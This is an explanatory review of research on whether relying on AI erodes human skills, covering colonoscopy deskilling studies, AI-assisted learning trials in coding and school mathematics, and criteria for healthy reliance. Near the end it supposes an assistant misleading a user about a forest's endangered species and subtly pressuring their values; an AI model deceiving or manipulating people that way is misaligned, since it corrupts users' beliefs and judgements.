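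A well-run test can still miss a small loss. The two scores would differ by at least six points about 40% of the time even if the officer's true accuracy had not changed. An organiser would need about 950 cases in each test for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in true accuracy from 70% to 64%, but only about 90 to detect a fall to 50%. A manager can therefore detect a large loss of skill in one person, but has to pool results from many people to detect a small one.

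A real fall in performance can also have causes other than lost skill. Someone who has got used to help may look less carefully or give up sooner, yet still know how to do the work. A retest given while people still use the AI on other days picks up these changed habits as well as any lost skill. If they stopped using it months ago, the habits may have faded, but they may also have had time to practise.

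### Fewer adenomas found in Poland

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors' performance by their adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom they find an adenoma, because doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened to this rate at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

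The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the change to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
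|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Median age of patients | 62 | 59 |
| Share of patients who were men | 38.0% | 45.4% |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. It fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

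The study is observational, although its centres were taking part in a randomised trial called ACCEPT. Once AI was available, the trial switched it on or off by date, which determined which patients had it. But the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is the difference between the periods before and after AI became available. The study has no comparison group of doctors who never worked with AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall.

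### The criticisms and the replies

Margondai and colleagues summarise the main published criticisms: the two groups of patients differed, the researchers did not report withdrawal times, only 19 endoscopists took part, and the other measures of detection did not reliably fall.

The patients examined after AI arrived included more men, who have more adenomas, but they were also younger. Doctors in the study found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI arrived, almost the same as without the adjustment. So differences in age and sex don't explain the fall, but other differences might. The records didn't include a reason for the examination for 37% of the patients. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022,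 so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

The results with AI are also consistent with a change in the patients. After the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when it was on, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. That difference could be chance, but if the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen both with and without the AI, as it did.

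Withdrawal time is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. A doctor who hurries will find fewer adenomas, so withdrawal times could have shown whether the endoscopists were looking for less time or recognising less of what they saw. Budzyń and colleagues did not have these data, which they list as a limitation of the study.

With so few endoscopists, a handful can change the overall result. The five women among them did about a quarter of the procedures but account for nearly two-thirds of the fall. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Rates also fell furthest at centres where they started high. In comments reported by The Hospitalist, the researchers called this unexpected and took it as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be influenced. In their paper, they also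 offer a simpler explanation, regression to the mean, in which a group that scores unusually high in one period, partly through luck, tends to score closer to average in the next.

The last criticism is weaker than it looks, because the measures it relies on neither confirm nor contradict the main result. Margondai and colleagues find it hard to reconcile genuine skill loss with the lack of a significant fall in adenomas per colonoscopy or in advanced adenomas. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell by 20%, almost the same as the 21% relative fall in the detection rate, and the result missed statistical significance because the number varies so much between patients. Advanced adenomas did not fall, but they are so rare that the margin of error runs from a fall of nearly half to a rise of the same size.

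Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), said that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings. The critical review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and trends over time as possible explanations. Its search of the medical literature found direct evidence of deskilling in only this one study.

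Budzyń and colleagues answer that three months is too short for the skills of such experienced doctors to change much on their own. In their reply to letters in the same journal, printed with one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), they describe the study as designed to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question, and call for rigorous trials. They add that if the effect is real, trials comparing colonoscopies with and without AI would exaggerate AI's benefit, because doctors who had got used to AI would do worse than usual without it.

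The argument about experience also weakens the deskilling explanation. If such skills barely change in three months, lack of practice is unlikely to have caused so quick a fall, especially since the endoscopists still did 47% of diagnostic colonoscopies without AI in the later period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the AI was off. That would be a change in attention, which matters just as much to the patient but calls for a remedy other than retraining.

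Van de Sande and colleagues offer another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and focus more on other parts. An endoscopist might scan each image less closely but take more care to expose hidden parts of the bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or misleading. They recommend tracking performance separately with and without AI, which any organisation could do. The Polish study doesn't show whether the doctors got better at anything else.

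### No lasting loss in Norway

A later trial tested doctors after they stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics between 2021 and 2025. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and together they performed 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian studies.

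The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp estimated by eye to be 5 millimetres or larger. A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, including adenomas.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their unadjusted detection rate was also higher afterwards than at the start, mostly because three of the seven, who were among those with lower rates, did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. Once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before the AI (1.03 times as high). The experienced group's rate did not change reliably in any phase. Three of its members ended with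 a lower rate than they began with, and three ended with a higher one.

The trial therefore neither confirms nor directly contradicts the Polish result. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger when doctors alternate like this, and may disappear after the AI is removed. If so, deskilling would be a greater concern for a hospital that alternates between working with and without AI than for one whose system fails permanently.

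Other explanations are also possible. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. People who never come to rely on a tool are unlikely to lose skill through it. The measure also ignores small polyps, so a doctor could miss more of those without changing the results. The margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, but not one as steep as the main Polish estimate.

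Like the Polish study, the trial had no comparison group without AI. This matters most for the less experienced doctors, whose last phase came about 17 months after their first on average. They might have improved over that time anyway, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same objection to a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after a hospital introduced it.

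### What ten minutes of help can do

Experiments with random assignment provide the missing comparison group. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions and were randomly assigned to do so with or without an assistant based on GPT-5. The assistant already had the solution to each fraction problem, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final questions to answer alone. Participants could skip any question.

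| | People in the analysis | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test without knowing any fractions. The exclusions removed about a quarter of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it, which left more of the weaker participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a pretest taken without AI. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer reliable.

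How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% of those who asked for hints and 77% of people who never had the assistant. The groups had scored about the same on the pretest. But people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

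These results are good evidence of a short-term effect but weak evidence of lost skill, because adults do not forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. In each experiment, skipped questions accounted for about half the gap. Participants earned a fixed fee, and the researchers had told them that wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping was an easy choice. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder.

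The people without AI had also just spent ten minutes practising, so part of the gap may be due to their warm-up rather than any damage to the others. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use. This gives managers a reason not to judge someone's skill on the first few cases after switching the AI off. A few warm-up cases and some reason to try hard would make the retest fairer.

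### Pilots and accountants

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In 2014, for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested how this prolonged use was affecting pilots' manual flying. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation, and the researchers counted significant deviations from speed, altitude or course.

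Manual flying skills held up well, even among pilots who said they rarely practised. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that pilots had more trouble with tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. With all the aids off, crews had to remember where they were and work out where they should be going. Casner told Inside Science that this was "flat-out intellectual work", and he saw the more worrying problems there.

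This result suggests testing how well staff judge unusual situations, and not only whether they can carry out routine steps, because they may still manage the steps after their judgement has weakened. For the grants officer, a retest should include applications that don't fit the usual pattern, as well as standard budget checks. But Casner and colleagues had no scores from the same pilots before they began flying automated aircraft, and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so some of the pilots may always have found it hard to navigate without a map.

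The accountants described in Scientific American offer a closer parallel to office work. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied an IT services firm whose managers discontinued a program that handled accounting and reporting for fixed assets, such as equipment. The software had seemed to work well, but after the firm stopped using it, both the accountants' daily work and the firm's processes suffered.

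Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this latent deskilling because nobody could see the loss while the software was running. The case is a strong argument for testing people before a system fails, but it is limited as a measurement of skill loss. It covers one firm, with no baseline for unaided performance and no comparison group. Some of the disruption could also have come from losing records and routines that the software had held.

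The table compares the five studies with the design set out above.

| | Unaided baseline | Exposure | Unaided retest | Comparison group | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes | About three months | Yes, while AI was in use on other days | No | Partly, through adjustment |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Yes | About 70 to 310 colonoscopies per doctor | Yes, after AI was removed | No | Partly, through adjustment |
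| Liu and colleagues, last two experiments | Yes | About ten minutes | Yes, immediately | Yes, by random assignment | Yes, identical questions |
| Casner and colleagues | No | Prolonged use at work | Yes, in a simulator | No | Not applicable without a baseline |
| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | No | More than ten years | No formal test | No | No |

The strongest study design covered the shortest exposure to automation. People who had relied on automation for years showed the clearest difficulties, but nobody had measured their skills before they started using it.

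### Evidence that tools do not erode skill

The two meta-analyses of calculator research mentioned earlier, by Hembree and Dessart in 1986 and Ellington in 2003, are the best-known evidence against the view that a tool weakens whatever skill it assists. They are less useful for predicting what will happen to the grants officer, because the pupils were still learning and had teachers who planned the calculator into their lessons. The scores that matter most for deskilling are from tests taken without a calculator, but the summary by Margondai and colleagues does not separate these from the rest.

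The large meta-analysis on ageing by Benge and Scullin (2025) compares the "digital dementia" hypothesis, that relying on technology speeds up mental decline, with the "technological reserve" hypothesis, that using it helps to protect the mind. Older people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, which favours the second hypothesis. But people whose thinking has begun to decline may give up their computers and phones, which could explain some of the link.

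Research on navigation suggests that relying on a tool can weaken a skill. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. The study had the advantage of following the same people over time, but they chose how much to use the technology. The contrast with calculators suggests that the effect depends on how much the tool leaves the person to do, since a driver who follows spoken directions may not have to think about the route.

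One widely discussed experiment with generative AI provides little evidence about whether people have lost skills. According to Margondai and colleagues, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no aid. Those using the language model had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and in the first session 83% of them could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Weaker connectivity during an assisted task may only mean that the task was easier. Failing to quote the essay shows that people remember little of a text they did not compose, but they may still be able to write one alone. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and Kohrs and colleagues (2026) have since published a comment documenting problems in its analysis and reporting.

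### Whether skills come back

Researchers know very little about the recovery of lost skills. None of these studies measured a loss of skill and then retested people after they had practised without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues did not follow their endoscopists after the AI was withdrawn. Pedersen and colleagues did, but they measured no loss, so their study could not show recovery. Their suggestion that deskilling fades once the AI has gone is an inference from comparing two studies. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

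The only direct account comes from Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, who describe how the accounting firm and its employees used various coping strategies to recover from losing the software. So an organisation can get through such a loss, but work can return to normal without anybody regaining the old skill. For example, a firm can write step-by-step instructions or pass the task to the one person who remembers how to do it.

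An organisation can investigate why scores fell by adding a period of practice without the AI to its own test. Suppose the grants team's average falls from 70 to 58, while a comparison group stays at 70. The team then judges applications without the AI for a month, with someone telling them which answers were wrong, and takes a short unaided test each week. If scores return to 70 in the first week, the officers had probably just stopped looking carefully. If scores climb slowly, the officers had lost skill and are relearning it, and the team knows roughly how long it would need to recover if the AI became unavailable. If scores stay at 58, a month of practice is not enough, and the council should not count on these officers to take over at short notice.

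The same procedure would not work for a trainee who joined after the AI arrived. She has no earlier score to return to, so a low result could mean that she learns slowly or that she has never had to do the work herself.

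## Testing whether learners still acquire skills

A trainee who joins the grants team after it adopts the new AI could judge 100 applications in her first month and get about 95 right by accepting whatever the AI recommends. Her record would look better than any officer's working alone, yet she might know almost nothing about the scheme's rules.

The test for deskilling would also miss this never-skilling, because it checks for a drop in skill, and a beginner should be improving. Suppose officers who trained before the AI arrived went from 55 right answers out of 100 to 70 in their first year, while the new trainee's unaided score goes from 55 to 58. She has improved, but she scores 12 points lower than she would have under the old training. To see this, her supervisor has to compare her unaided score with an estimate of what she would have scored if she had trained without the AI. Randomised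 trials can provide both.

### Programmers learning a new library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They randomly assigned 26 of them to work with a chat assistant beside the code editor. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, could see their code, and could write a full, correct answer to both of the study's tasks. All 52 programmers could search the web.

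Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept counting while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because syntax errors are easy to look up.

People who had worked with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, compared with about 67% for people who had worked without it. Shen and Tamkin call the gap 17%, but the difference they report, 4.15 points out of 27, is closer to 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on reading code, although they did not plan this breakdown in advance. It may have been widest on debugging because the AI group had less practice at working out why a Trio program fails, which people reviewing AI-written code also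 have to do. In the recordings, the median person with AI ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the median person without it, and errors that came from misunderstanding Trio were much rarer in the AI group.

The AI group was not reliably faster. Average times were similar, although everyone with AI finished both tasks and four people without it ran out of time. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. In a pilot with 20 people, those with AI were clearly faster, but several without it got stuck on basic Python syntax. The researchers added syntax hints to the main study so that it would measure learning about Trio.

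### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | People | What they did | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative AI debugging | 4 | Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code | 31 min | 24% |
| Progressive AI reliance | 4 | Asked a question or two at first, then handed over all the coding | 22 min | 35% |
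| AI delegation | 4 | Had the assistant write everything | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Conceptual inquiry | 7 | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | 2 | Had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people who debugged through the assistant or handed work over to it averaged about 33% on the quiz. The 12 who asked for concepts or explanations averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people with no AI. Typing the code by hand made little difference. The two highest scorers let the assistant write their code, and people who retyped its code did no better than people who pasted it. The successful users all used the assistant's answers to understand the library. The iterative debuggers asked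 many questions and took the longest, but they asked for a fix each time. A supervisor who counted a trainee's questions or hours could therefore mistake this pattern for diligence.

People who delegated everything finished two and a half minutes faster on average than those who used conceptual inquiry, but they scored 26 points lower. As in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people chose how to use the assistant, so delegating may not have caused the difference in scores. The averages are also very rough because each group had only two to seven people. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar weakness because people chose whether to ask for AI help with logic puzzles. Those who had asked later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

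This problem does not affect the main comparison, between having the assistant and not having it, but that comparison has other limits. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it could not measure what participants would remember a month later. Only four of the 52 participants had less than four years' coding experience, so most were new to Trio but not to programming. Participants received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to learn.

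The assistant was also a chat model, whereas many programmers now use agents that write and run code on their own. Shen and Tamkin did not test an agent, but they expect agents to harm learning more because they require even less human input. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in the company's fellowship programme. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so a finding that AI harms learning would go against its commercial interest.

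### A plain chatbot and a guided tutor

School students are closer to true beginners. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised it, and then they took a closed-book exam without AI. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised.

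The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with their books and notes, with a plain chatbot, or with a guided tutor. Both AI tools ran on GPT-4 and looked the same to students. The plain chatbot's hidden instructions contained the problem and a request to help the student solve it. The guided tutor's instructions also contained the correct solution and the mistakes teachers expected. These instructions required the tutor to ask for the student's work first, start with as little help as possible, and never reveal the full solution.

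The table uses figures from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The score for each of the two AI groups is the average score of the group using books and notes plus the estimated effect of that AI group's tool.

| Practised with | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guided tutor | 65% | 32% |

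Reports of this trial usually give relative changes. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about five marks out of 100. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had almost no effect on exam scores. Its safeguards prevented the harm but produced no extra learning measurable on the exam.

Students who used the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those who used the guided tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A trainee's belief that the AI is teaching her a lot is therefore weak evidence that it is.

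Bastani and colleagues considered whether exam scores were lower because the chatbot had taught students wrong methods or because students had used it as a crutch. When the researchers asked it for answers, it was right only 51% of the time. But they found no evidence that its logical errors on practice problems carried over to the matching exam problems, which suggests that students had copied the answers without following the reasoning. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" A more accurate chatbot would have improved their practice scores further without giving them more reason to think.

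The trial covers one school, and the exam came at the end of the same session. The trial also cannot separate the effect of withholding answers from the effect of giving the tutor correct solutions, since the guided tutor had both features.

### When an AI tutor beat a class

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports a much better result from a trial at Harvard, in which 194 students took two physics lessons, one on surface tension and one on fluid flow. One group took the first lesson at home with an AI tutor and the second in class, and the other group did the reverse. The class used active learning, in which students work on problems together and the instructor gives feedback.

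The median test score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after a class and 4.5 after a session with the AI tutor. The gain with the tutor was more than twice as large, and students spent a median of 49 minutes with it, compared with 60 minutes in class. The published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), says only that students learned "significantly more". Fewer students completed the test after the AI lesson (142) than after the class (174), so the results may leave out some who struggled at home. When Kestin and colleagues accounted for earlier test scores, the tutor's advantage was still about 0.63 standard deviations.

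The tutor built by Kestin and colleagues, like the guided tutor in Turkey, worked from correct step-by-step solutions. KQED reports that it was instructed to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Kestin and colleagues found that written instructions alone could not keep it to the structure of a longer problem, so they built the software to take students through each part in order. With the plain chatbot in Turkey, students decided what to ask for, and most asked for the solution.

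The studies also made different comparisons, which may explain why the Harvard tutor raised scores and the Turkish one only avoided lowering them. The Turkish students had already had a lesson from their teacher, so the tutor could add only to their practice. At Harvard the tutor replaced the lesson, and students could work at their own pace. The Harvard result shows that AI can teach people who are trying to learn. People usually use an AI office assistant to finish work such as a memo, so it is more like the plain chatbot, although some AI companies now offer a study mode. Kestin and colleagues advise against replacing teachers with AI tutors.

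*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes several other trials, which had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations among 211 people, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gain was concentrated among those who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. In a trial by Fan and colleagues (2025), ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what people knew.

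Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that requiring students to practise until they got three correct answers in a row did not by itself improve their scores on a later mathematics test. Scores seemed to improve when the routine included AI help, but the gain was only marginally significant and was mostly on material that students had practised.

### What is known about medical trainees

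Most of the medical evidence measures how well trainees perform while using AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes a randomised trial in which software that marks suspected growths raised trainees' adenoma detection rate by 13 percentage points, with the most junior trainees gaining most. But *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of such trials, notes that none tested the trainees afterwards without the software. The trials therefore show that the software helps trainees' patients now, but not whether trainees are learning to find growths themselves.

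*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study, compared the independent work of endoscopists after training either with AI detection or conventionally. It reported better quality measures for those trained with AI. This is evidence against never-skilling, but the study used past records and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists, who had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, finished at about the same level as they started.

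AI has also done well when used to teach. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 radiology residents learned to read ultrasound scans. Those who trained with a computer aid averaged 52 points, those with an expert teacher 54, and those who studied alone 38. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, students who trained with AI on 100 cases got better at spotting hip fractures, while another group who trained with it on 15 chest X-rays did no better than students without AI. The number of cases may matter as much as the software.

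The stronger claims, that a generation of doctors will never learn these skills, are forecasts. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) explains how this could happen. Doctors build up "illness scripts", mental summaries of how a disease usually presents, partly by telling similar conditions apart. If an AI makes the distinction for them, the script may not form, and the AI is likely to help most with the ambiguous cases where doctors would otherwise practise making it. Greengrass also describes mis-skilling, in which a doctor absorbs an AI's errors and repeats them in later reasoning, and proposes ways to test both hypotheses. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* also warns that early-career physicians may fail to acquire essential skills, but it is an opinion piece that rates its own evidence as Level V, the grade for expert opinion.

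### The loss of junior tasks

Simple work has long doubled as training. A trainee solicitor who summarises 500 contracts a year also learns what a normal contract looks like. If one contract in 50 contains a dangerous clause, she sees ten such clauses a year, but only one if an AI writes the summaries and she reads just 50 contracts in full. The firm still gets its summaries, and its accounts don't record the lost training.

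Employers have a strong reason to make this exchange. Shen and Tamkin cite studies of call centres, consulting, legal work and writing in which AI tended to raise output most for less experienced workers, who often have the most left to learn.

The trials suggest that people who hand a task to AI tend to learn less about it, at least over an hour or a few weeks. Predicting a shortage of experienced solicitors in ten years also requires assuming that juniors won't learn the skill later or elsewhere, that firms won't change their training, and that the skill will still matter. None of the trials followed beginners from their first job to independent practice, so the long-term loss of expertise remains a forecast, as it was when Bainbridge made it about process plants.

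Some junior tasks, such as reformatting spreadsheets, also teach very little after the first few attempts. Before giving a task to an AI, an employer can ask senior staff what they learned from doing it and which mistakes they learned to spot. If they can name something, trainees need another way to learn it.

### A test for one trainee

A supervisor can check a trainee's progress with a few hours of unaided work for each main topic.

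1. **Choose what she must be able to do alone.** The grants trainee should decide ordinary applications, find planted mistakes in finished assessments, and explain her reasons. Facts she could look up in seconds can stay out of the test.
2. **Take a baseline in her first week,** before she starts using the AI.
3. **Test her twice after each topic.** She does new cases of similar difficulty on the day she finishes, and more about a month later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) argues that none of the main trials so far replaces a delayed test of whether people can check work themselves.
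4. **Make sure the AI is off.** In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite clearer instructions. Sitting in the same room is more reliable than a rule.
5. **Ask her to predict her score.** If her prediction is far too high, she may not see any reason to change how she works.
6. **Find a comparison.** Scores from earlier trainees are useful if the cases were similar. Otherwise, half of a group of trainees can learn budget checks with the AI and eligibility rules without it, while the other half do the opposite, much as the Harvard students swapped lessons.

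| Result | Likely meaning | What to look at next |
|---|---|---|
| Strong with the AI, but no better alone than in her first week | She is completing the work without learning it | Whether her messages to the AI ask for answers or explanations |
| Strong alone on the day, weak a month later | She learned the topic and forgot it | How often she has used it since without help |
| Good at ordinary cases, poor at finding planted mistakes | She has seen too few things go wrong | How many errors she has had to diagnose herself |
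| Weak both with and without the AI | The AI may not be the main problem | Her teaching, her workload and the difficulty of the cases |
| Improving alone about as fast as trainees without AI | Her use of it is doing no visible harm | The same test on the next topic |

A rise from 8 to 13 right answers out of 20 could easily be luck, but a rise from 16 to 26 out of 40 probably isn't. A supervisor with time for only 20 cases should wait for a second result before changing a trainee's work.

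The trainee also needs to know what the score is for. Greengrass argues that records of a doctor's reasoning help learning only if the doctor can show doubt without fear that someone will use it against them. The same is probably true for a grants trainee. If she thinks a low score could make her fail her probation, she has reason to hide what she doesn't understand or to use the AI in secret. The supervisor can reserve these tests for deciding what she practises next, and set a separate test, announced in advance, before she signs off decisions alone.

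## Deciding which reliance is healthy

If further tests confirm that the grants officer has lost some skill because she now rarely judges applications herself, her manager still has to decide whether this matters. The shopkeeper's arithmetic also weakened after he started using a spreadsheet, and he may be right not to mind.

There are at least five criteria for calling someone's reliance on an AI healthy:

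1. The results are better with the AI than without it.
2. The person would approve of the reliance after thinking it over.
3. The person ends up with accurate beliefs, value judgements that are their own, and actions that fit their values.
4. People can still supervise the AI, and can manage if it fails.
5. People still exercise their own judgement, which has worth in itself.

Four cases help to show where these criteria agree and disagree:

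- A driver follows satellite navigation everywhere and can no longer cross her own city without it.
- A shop owner asks an assistant for a program that reorders stock. He wants working code and no lesson.
- A man asks an assistant what to write to his girlfriend and sends her its messages word for word.
- A doctor finds more growths than she used to when an AI marks them on the screen, and fewer than she used to when it is off.

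The doctor is hypothetical, since the Polish colonoscopy study found lower detection without AI but no gain with it.

### Better results

The argument for judging reliance by its results is that other people usually have to live with those results. A patient wants the doctor to find the growth, and doesn't benefit if she works without AI and misses it.

The strongest objection is that a doctor can score well with the AI while getting worse without it. Suppose she used to find 70 of every 100 growths, and now finds 80 with the AI and 60 without it. If the AI runs in 90% of her examinations, she finds 78 overall, so her patients as a group are better off. If it runs in only 40%, she finds 68, fewer than before the hospital bought it. A manager who looked only at her scores with the AI on would report a ten-point gain in both cases. Even when the average improves, patients examined without the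 AI get worse care than they would have before.

Some results are also hard to define. The girlfriend may reply faster and more warmly to the scripted messages. Whether that is a better result depends on whether the man wanted warm replies or wanted her to know him.

### Endorsement on reflection

Another approach is to let people decide which skills they want to keep. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, accepts reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the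 person having other sources of support.

A person can enjoy something without endorsing it on reflection. For example, they might enjoy an evening of flattering conversation but wish a week later that they had phoned a friend instead. The criterion also explains why the same behaviour can be healthy for one person and not for another. The shop owner and a computing student could request and receive the same code, but only the student would have reason to regret not writing it themselves.

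For information and advice, Anthropic adds the condition that people's trust must respond to how reliable the source is. They can meet it even with a source they cannot check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia. Many participants in the experiments on cognitive surrender would fail this condition, since their confidence did not reliably fall as they received more wrong answers.

The test depends on what a person would approve of if they thought about it, but usually nobody asks them. An assistant or a manager therefore has to guess, and a company that earns money when people use its product has a reason to guess that they would approve. A person's approval also does little to show that their reliance is healthy when it could harm someone else. The doctor may be happy to rely on the AI, but her patient is the one at risk if she misses a growth when the AI is off. The hardest objection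 is that long reliance may change the judgement a person uses to decide whether they approve of it.

### Accurate beliefs and a person's own values

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions do not fit their values. This criterion does not depend on approval. They define values as deep principles that guide someone across many situations, and hold that people must discover these for themselves.

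In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead them to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might pressure them, without their noticing, into thinking that economic needs outweigh protecting nature. Or they might know the facts and want to save the forest, but run short of time and submit an AI-drafted comment that misstates their position. They haven't lost the skill to write the comment themselves, but their action no longer expresses what they value. The same is true of the policy officer if she still prefers option B when she submits the case for option A.

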